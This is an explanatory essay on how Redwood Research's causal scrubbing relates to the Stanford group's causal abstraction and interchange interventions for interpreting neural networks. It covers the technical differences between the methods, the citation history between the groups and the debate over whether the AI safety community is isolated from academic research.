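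This correctly describes the aim of causal scrubbing, but the three-variable model is not the researcher's explanation of the network. The model has the same form whether the researcher is testing a claim about parentheses or induction heads. The explanation affects only which sources Scrub may draw. Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing never intervenes on the explanation itself, so it doesn't show that interventions on the explanation correspond to interventions on the network. They use the same three-variable model for methods that ablate everything outside a circuit. The restatement therefore groups causal scrubbing with ablation methods, even though scrubbing also replaces activations inside the circuit.

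Their formula for the score doesn't match Redwood's either. It is

E[ 1( scrubbed output = expected output ) ],

the share of scrubbed runs in which the output is what it should be. Geiger and colleagues call this equivalent to Redwood's measure of how much performance the network keeps. But Redwood compares average losses, which can give a different result: the false hypothesis about the "*a* OR *b*" network recovers 100% of the loss but scores 75% if the researcher counts matching outputs.

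The general theory can accommodate Redwood's score, because it doesn't require a yes-or-no comparison of outputs. If the researcher instead records the change in loss in each run, with its sign, the average is

E[ loss after scrubbing − loss before scrubbing ],

which is the scrubbed loss minus the intact loss. Redwood's percentage is a rescaled version of this difference. Causal abstraction is thus broad enough to include causal scrubbing, but the version that Geiger and colleagues wrote down is a different and sometimes stricter test.

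### Verdicts on trained networks

All these disagreements come from constructed examples. Jenner and colleagues thought the methods would probably often give similar results in practice, but they reported no measurements. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of the two tests' scores for the same hypotheses about trained networks.

The two tests overlap most closely on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. In a comment on Redwood Research's post, Buck Shlegeris describes Redwood's causal scrubbing results on this task as "mediocre". These results can't be compared with the Stanford group's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70% in the residual stream, because that figure is for one variable in one place, whereas Redwood tried to explain the whole behaviour.

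Other evidence compares causal scrubbing with simpler ablations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits that are not fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standards. In early experiments, even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, which the researchers used instead. They also explain why swapping activations between matched prompts can be too lenient. In one task, both prompts in a pair contain the same variable name, so a swap can't reveal whether a circuit omits the part that copies it. Stanford's test would miss the same omission if its sources came only from such pairs.

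Explanations of very small networks have done better under causal scrubbing. A commenter on Redwood's post used it to check explanations of networks that do modular arithmetic and found that they held up quite well. Shlegeris suspects that few people have built on the method because it is moderately annoying to implement and makes their explanations look bad, in a field that doesn't focus much on checking whether explanations are faithful. This would also explain the lack of direct comparisons.

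*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate causal claims. It estimates that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Researchers need to know whether the two tests would rank such incomplete explanations in the same order. The constructed examples offer little guidance, because in most of them an explanation scores perfectly on one test and fails the other.

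## What the two groups knew of each other's work

Redwood's researchers knew about Stanford's method before they published causal scrubbing, but say they forgot to cite it. Readers soon noticed the similarity. Contact between the groups began with comments on a forum and, over the next two years, came to include feedback on a draft. In 2025, people from both groups published a review of the field together.

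### The comments on Redwood's post

After Redwood Research published its post on 3 December 2022, a reader commented that causal scrubbing seemed very similar to recent work from the Stanford AI Lab. Someone replied that it was "a pretty different algorithm" obviously aimed at a related problem, but did not explain the difference.

Erik Jenner, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, was working on a third method and suspected that all three were much alike. In a long comment, Jenner argued that Stanford and Redwood had the same basic idea. He could find only four differences:

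1. Stanford's test needs the network and the high-level model to give the same kind of output, while causal scrubbing does not.
2. The Stanford paper he had looked at scored a hypothesis by the largest set of inputs on which it held perfectly, while Redwood used an average.
3. Stanford's replacements could change values in the high-level model.
4. Stanford's researchers apparently made one replacement at a time, while Redwood made all of them at once.

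Jenner regarded these as different ways of implementing one idea, and asked what else the reply might have meant.

Another reader pointed out that the list was already out of date. By this reader's count, the paper that Geiger and colleagues released in January 2023 left only one of the four differences, the freedom to make replacements that change the output. Jenner agreed that this was the most important remaining difference, but thought the scores still differed too. He had at first assumed that causal scrubbing made only some of the replacements that Stanford's test allows. He now saw that treeification also lets it make replacements that Stanford's test does not allow. He knew of hypotheses on which the two tests disagreed, but was unsure how serious or widespread the disagreements were.

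Later work partly supports both the reply and Jenner. The two methods share the same basic operation, but the choices that Jenner first treated as implementation details can change whether an explanation passes or fails.

His list also shows how easily an interested reader could compare the wrong versions, since it described only one of the Stanford group's scores although the group had already proposed IIA. Anyone at Redwood who knew only the earlier papers would have had the same outdated view that Stanford's test replaced one variable at a time and could not assess a whole explanation at once, and "a pretty different algorithm" would then have seemed a fair description.

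### The forgotten citation

Redwood's post did not cite Stanford's work. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, criticized the AI safety community for neglecting research outside it. A commenter suggested causal scrubbing as a possible further example and quoted the Stanford AI Lab article on causal abstraction. One of the post's authors replied on behalf of the group that they had been "quite familiar" with Geiger's work before writing the post and considered it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it and hoped to correct this in a forthcoming paper.

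This statement is not conclusive, because authors accused of overlooking earlier work have a reason to appear well read. But it includes an admission of error and fits the other evidence. Redwood's paper on indirect object identification had cited the Stanford group in November 2022, and the first commenter under the causal scrubbing post already treated Stanford's method as familiar. Most likely, Redwood's authors knew the work, did not consider it closely related to their own, and left it out by accident.

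Nobody has said when the causal scrubbing team became familiar with the Stanford papers. Even if the team knew them before writing the post, it may not have known them before inventing the method. Buck Shlegeris later recalled that the team started its experiments around November 2022, only weeks before publication, so someone on the team might have read the papers before, while or after designing the algorithm.

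The best testimony on this is the 2023 comparison's statement that the methods developed "mostly independently". Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote the comparison, had also worked on causal scrubbing. Geiger and Lawrence Chan, a co-author of causal scrubbing, both gave feedback on the comparison, so people from each side had a chance to object to the phrase.

In the draft from about the start of November 2022, Chan and colleagues wrote that "there hasn't been much work" on how well an interpretation explains the behaviour in question. This is puzzling if they knew the Stanford papers, which address exactly that question. The published post omits the sentence and claims only that researchers have generally relied on ad hoc methods. Someone may have mentioned Stanford's work to them in the meantime, or they may just have been tightening their introduction. They may also have known the papers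 all along without counting them as mechanistic interpretability.

The forthcoming paper does not seem to have appeared, probably because Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after the post. The post's related work section still does not mention Stanford. The connection appears only in the comments, where Jenner later linked to the comparison of the methods.

### From comments to shared authorship

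Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Egor Zverev published that comparison on 8 June 2023, six months after Redwood's post. It was the first to put the methods into a common notation. Jenny Nitishinskaya, a causal scrubbing author who had not worked on the comparison, responded that she liked it but disagreed that treeification makes causal scrubbing stricter. Nitishinskaya thought the main benefit of treeification was that it lets researchers state a wider range of hypotheses.

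Half a year after the first comment, Nitishinskaya, one of causal scrubbing's authors, could discuss Stanford's method in detail. Nitishinskaya thought that other methods, including Stanford's, could also work on rewritten and treeified graphs, but didn't know whether their proponents would endorse this.

Nitishinskaya also distinguished causal scrubbing's most fundamental features from limitations that remained only because nobody had yet written up an extension. Redwood Research had been working on one such extension. Its post describes a generalised version in which a hypothesis can make some replacements more likely than others, so that two inputs need to agree only approximately on a continuous feature. A computer could also search for such hypotheses by adjusting them gradually. The post mentions unsolved conceptual problems, such as how to combine two hypotheses, but does not fully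 explain the method, so outsiders comparing the two approaches could judge only part of what Redwood had tried.

On 9 December 2023, Geiger presented his work to safety researchers at an event held by FAR AI, a safety research organisation. In the talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, 2023), he compared neural networks to hurricanes and brains, which are also hard to understand and control because they have so many densely connected small parts. He offered causal abstraction as a source of tools for mechanistic interpretability, the field in which Redwood had placed causal scrubbing a year earlier.

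The Stanford group's theory paper, called *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* in January 2023, changed in the same direction. In July 2024, Geiger and colleagues gave it a new subtitle, *A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability*, and added causal scrubbing to the methods the theory covers. Jenner had suggested in the 2023 comparison that causal abstraction could serve as a common framework for all three methods, with causal scrubbing as the case that works on treeified graphs. Geiger had given feedback on the comparison, so he had probably read the suggestion. It is unknown whether the suggestion prompted the revision, since the theory was already general enough to cover many methods.

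None of the revised paper's eleven authors had worked on causal scrubbing, which may be why their restatement differs from Redwood's algorithm in how it treats unimportant nodes and computes the score. Someone who had implemented the original would probably have noticed both differences.

The final version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in May 2025. By then Geiger and three of his co-authors belonged to a research group called Pr(Ai)²R, while the other seven were at Stanford, so "the Stanford group" is no longer quite accurate. The paper had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was also Redwood's main funder. In February 2025 the foundation published a list of AI safety research directions it wanted to support, with a link to Redwood's post. Money intended for AI safety was therefore reaching both lines of work, though this does not show that either group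 influenced the other.

By January 2025, Geiger, Casper, Garriga-Alonso and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, a fourth member of the causal scrubbing team, had co-written the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Garriga-Alonso had by then left Redwood for FAR AI, and Goldowsky-Dill had left it for Apollo Research, another safety organisation. Their other co-authors came from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from universities including Harvard and MIT. This contact was between individuals and came after Redwood had stopped working on the subject.

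### What became of causal scrubbing

In December 2022, Redwood expected causal scrubbing to be a big part of its future interpretability research. Reviewing the post later, Shlegeris considered the work a solid intellectual contribution but thought its main product was negative results, which convinced the team to abandon interpretability. He was glad the team had stopped and wished it had never started. He judged the overall impact to be fairly low because the negative results had not had much influence on anyone else.

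Besides the effort the method takes and the low scores it gives, Shlegeris mentioned that Redwood had not convinced many people that an explanation with a low score is wrong in an important way. This is not surprising, because he had written a few months after publication that he didn't know what the scores meant, and a researcher whose explanation recovered 50% of the loss had no agreed reason to give it up.

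In a reply to the review, another researcher accepted that low scores had discouraged people but listed several uses, mostly on very small networks such as those that do modular arithmetic. Marius Hobbhahn and Stefan Heimersheim had used tests in the style of causal scrubbing on two puzzles set by Casper, in which contestants had to work out what function a small network had learned. They published their solutions in May 2023. Jenner's own research was closely related and still active.

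A person can hope to explain nearly everything a very small network does. An almost complete explanation gets a high score, so the test usefully confirms it. Even a careful explanation of a language model omits a great deal, so the test mostly confirms that the explanation is incomplete, which the researcher already knew.

Using the method also took help. Scheurer and colleagues, who looked for the method's failures in March 2023, thank Redwood for its software, computing resources and materials from REMIX, its interpretability research programme. Three of causal scrubbing's authors advised them. Redwood was generous to a project looking for faults in its method, but it was probably less able to give such support after it left the field.

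The forum's list of pages that link to Redwood's post gives a rough measure of interest. It contains 36 entries from 2023, 16 from 2024 and 4 from 2025. Many are podcasts, newsletters, comments or duplicates, so far fewer are studies that used the method. But several are research on particular networks, including one that solves mazes, one that plays chess and one trained to search trees. The figures fit Shlegeris's account of limited follow-up better than they fit regular use of the method, though they leave out papers published elsewhere.

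One of those papers was OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025. In the discussion of Shlegeris's review, a commenter had asked whether his pessimism extended to circuits without labels, where researchers identify the parts of a network that perform a task but do not say what each part represents. Another participant answered that this would probably depend on the network's architecture and on how small the circuit had to be. OpenAI's researchers changed the architecture to get small circuits. They trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and then searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do a simple task. They fixed every node outside this part at its average activation.

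These circuits fall short of causal scrubbing's standard, though the researchers defended their use of mean ablation in an appendix. The defence is reasonable if the aim is to find which nodes a task needs, but not if it is to establish what those nodes represent. Networks designed to be easy to interpret offer the best chance so far for explanations to do well under causal scrubbing. The explanations of these networks still fell short, which supports Shlegeris's belief that very faithful explanations are out of reach for now. A leading company also measured its work against the method three years later, which suggests that the method had more influence than he thought.

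Causal scrubbing helped make resampling a common form of ablation, but few people have used the full recursive procedure. The most widely adopted part of Redwood's method is therefore an operation that Stanford's researchers had already been using under another name. The November 2026 survey that lists the two methods side by side treats them as separate tools, with little indication that one contains the other.

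### The argument about isolation

Casper's February 2023 criticism covered the safety community's interpretability research as a whole. He thought that most of it came from a few places whose members knew each other personally, and that it concentrated on a few approaches, including causal scrubbing. To show this narrowness, he cited a survey of interpretability he had co-written in 2022, in which only one of the 21 subsections was about circuits and only four drew significantly on the safety community's work. He had often heard people in the community advise newcomers to start a project rather than spend much time on the literature.

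As a result, Casper argued, the community kept rediscovering things and renaming them. His most detailed example is the neuron that responds to several unrelated features. Machine-learning researchers had studied this as "entanglement" since at least 2012 and had developed many methods to reduce it. Safety researchers later wrote about "polysemanticity" and "superposition", and their early papers hardly discussed the older work. Casper believed that these safety researchers had known about it, but he suspected that newer researchers learned only one of the two vocabularies.

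Casper's remarks on causal scrubbing were friendlier. Redwood had thanked him for feedback on its post, and he called the method an exciting way to test hypotheses. He was more worried about where the hypotheses would come from. He argued that a computer that finds them by removing whatever a task does not need is only compressing the network. Research from 2020 had shown that removing the right weights from an untrained network can leave a smaller one that performs a task. When a commenter asked why such a result should not generalise, Casper conceded that it might, but said that a part that can do something by itself does not necessarily do it inside the whole network.

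Casper, a specialist who was looking for duplicated research, knew both causal scrubbing and the wider literature, but he did not mention the method's overlap with Stanford's work. The commenter raised it. Casper may have missed the overlap or thought it not worth including. His omission suggests that the resemblance was less obvious at the time than it seems now that both methods have been written in the same notation.

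Some of the replies disputed the charge of reinvention. One commenter thought the word far too strong for one of Casper's examples, the link he drew between mechanistic interpretability and program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs). The same commenter also defended work on toy problems, saying it has often led to useful theories in science. Another defended reframing and reinventing as valuable in themselves. Casper answered that he did not know of a good case for isolation and asked for one. Later, a participant said it is normal for groups within one community to have their own terms and ways of thinking, but different if a group has cut itself off from the wider community. Another said the difference in terminology had confused them and held them back.

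Duplication can be hard to identify, as an argument about a related subject shows. One commenter claimed that finite factored sets, a theory of causality by the safety researcher Scott Garrabrant, reinvented an academic field called causal representation learning. The commenter reasoned that if hundreds of people are already working on a question, someone who has not read their work is unlikely to have a new answer. Another participant objected that Garrabrant knew the standard theory of causality and explicitly built on it, and that the academic paper offered as a precedent described the problem without solving it. The objector still accepted the general criticism, which Casper also made, that safety researchers were insular and often reinvented things.

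Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the same division through the history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", for which they distinguish four uses. The narrow technical sense requires causal claims about how a network works, while the broad technical sense covers any study of a network's internals. The narrow cultural sense refers to a particular community, which formed separately from an older one that studied language models in academic natural language processing. The broad cultural sense covers the whole field of interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the term's many meanings to the divide between the two communities.

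The Stanford papers tested causal claims about a network's internal steps, so they were mechanistic interpretability from the start under the narrow technical definition, though not under the narrow cultural one. This would explain how Chan and colleagues could know those papers and still write that there had been little work on their question. It also fits the change in the title of Geiger's paper, because Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how the older community came to adopt the word "mechanistic". The explanation is plausible but not proven, since Chan and colleagues have not said how they classified the Stanford papers in 2022.

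Redwood's staff may have been another factor. Critics wrote in 2023 that it hired almost exclusively from the effective altruism movement and had few senior machine-learning researchers. People with long academic careers might have realized sooner that a reviewer would ask about Stanford's work. But a lack of academic experience can't explain ignorance of the papers if Redwood's authors had read them.

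A single case can't show how often safety organisations overlook academic work, especially one that commenters singled out because the overlap was so noticeable, but it does show that reading the literature is not always enough. Casper's remedy was more engagement with outside research. Redwood's researchers said they had done some of the reading, but before publication they had not written down how the two methods differed. Doing so would have required them to compare the methods closely, and might have led them to ask earlier whether to average before or after comparing outputs.

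### Why two similar methods appeared

The simplest explanation is that Redwood duplicated existing work and could have avoided doing so. It spent months on a method whose central operation others had published two years before. The field then had two names for nearly every concept the methods shared, such as "resampling ablation" and "interchange intervention", or "correspondence" and "alignment". Jenner and his co-authors had to translate between the two vocabularies before anyone could see where the methods differed.

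However, Redwood could have saved only part of its effort, because the Stanford papers available in 2022 had no treeification and no procedure that tested every claim in an explanation at once. More effort was probably wasted afterwards, when each group had to develop software and find examples and failures that the two could have shared.

Both groups concluded that an explanation should predict the effect of swapping activations between inputs, though the Stanford group started from theories of causation and the logic of sentences, and Redwood from dissatisfaction with ablation experiments on transformers. This convergence might also count in favour of the idea, by suggesting that it is a natural one. The argument is weaker because Redwood was familiar with the Stanford papers and earlier mediation analysis may have influenced both groups.

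Even if the two groups had worked completely independently, their reaching the same idea would have shown only that it occurs readily to people with this problem, not that the resulting tests are reliable. Both groups chose to compare only outputs, for example, so both tests can accept an invented step that has no effect on the output, and their agreement would not reveal the error.

The groups' different aims explain more of the design. Redwood wanted a score that a computer could use to search for explanations, including ones no person would ever read, and wanted to account for a network's average performance without explaining noise. A single number from one heavily altered run suits those aims. The Stanford group wanted to know whether a network implements a particular algorithm, and later to train networks to do so. Both require the high-level model to predict a specific output after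 each replacement.

Jenner acknowledged this difference in motivation but found it less interesting, and the 2023 comparison calls the separate uses mostly a historical accident. Researchers could use either method for either purpose, or combine parts of the two. The difference in aims helps explain each group's choices, but those choices did not have to go together.

The groups also published in different ways, but journal delays did not keep Redwood from learning about causal abstraction. Redwood released its post about a month after the draft, while the Stanford group's theory paper took 28 months from submission to journal publication. The Stanford paper was public as a preprint from January 2023, however, and a commenter soon used it to correct Jenner's list. The Stanford group had also described its method in an article for general readers.

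The bigger difference is in what happened to each text after it first appeared. The Stanford group revised its paper twice before the journal published it, and one of the revisions added causal scrubbing. A commenter on Casper's criticism said that university researchers have more incentive to relate their work to what came before. Redwood could have edited its post at any time without approval, but nobody required it to. A correction appeared on the forum much sooner than it would have in a journal, but it reached fewer people. Redwood's post has 208 points from readers' votes and the comparison has 73, so many people who read about causal scrubbing probably never saw how it relates to Stanford's work.
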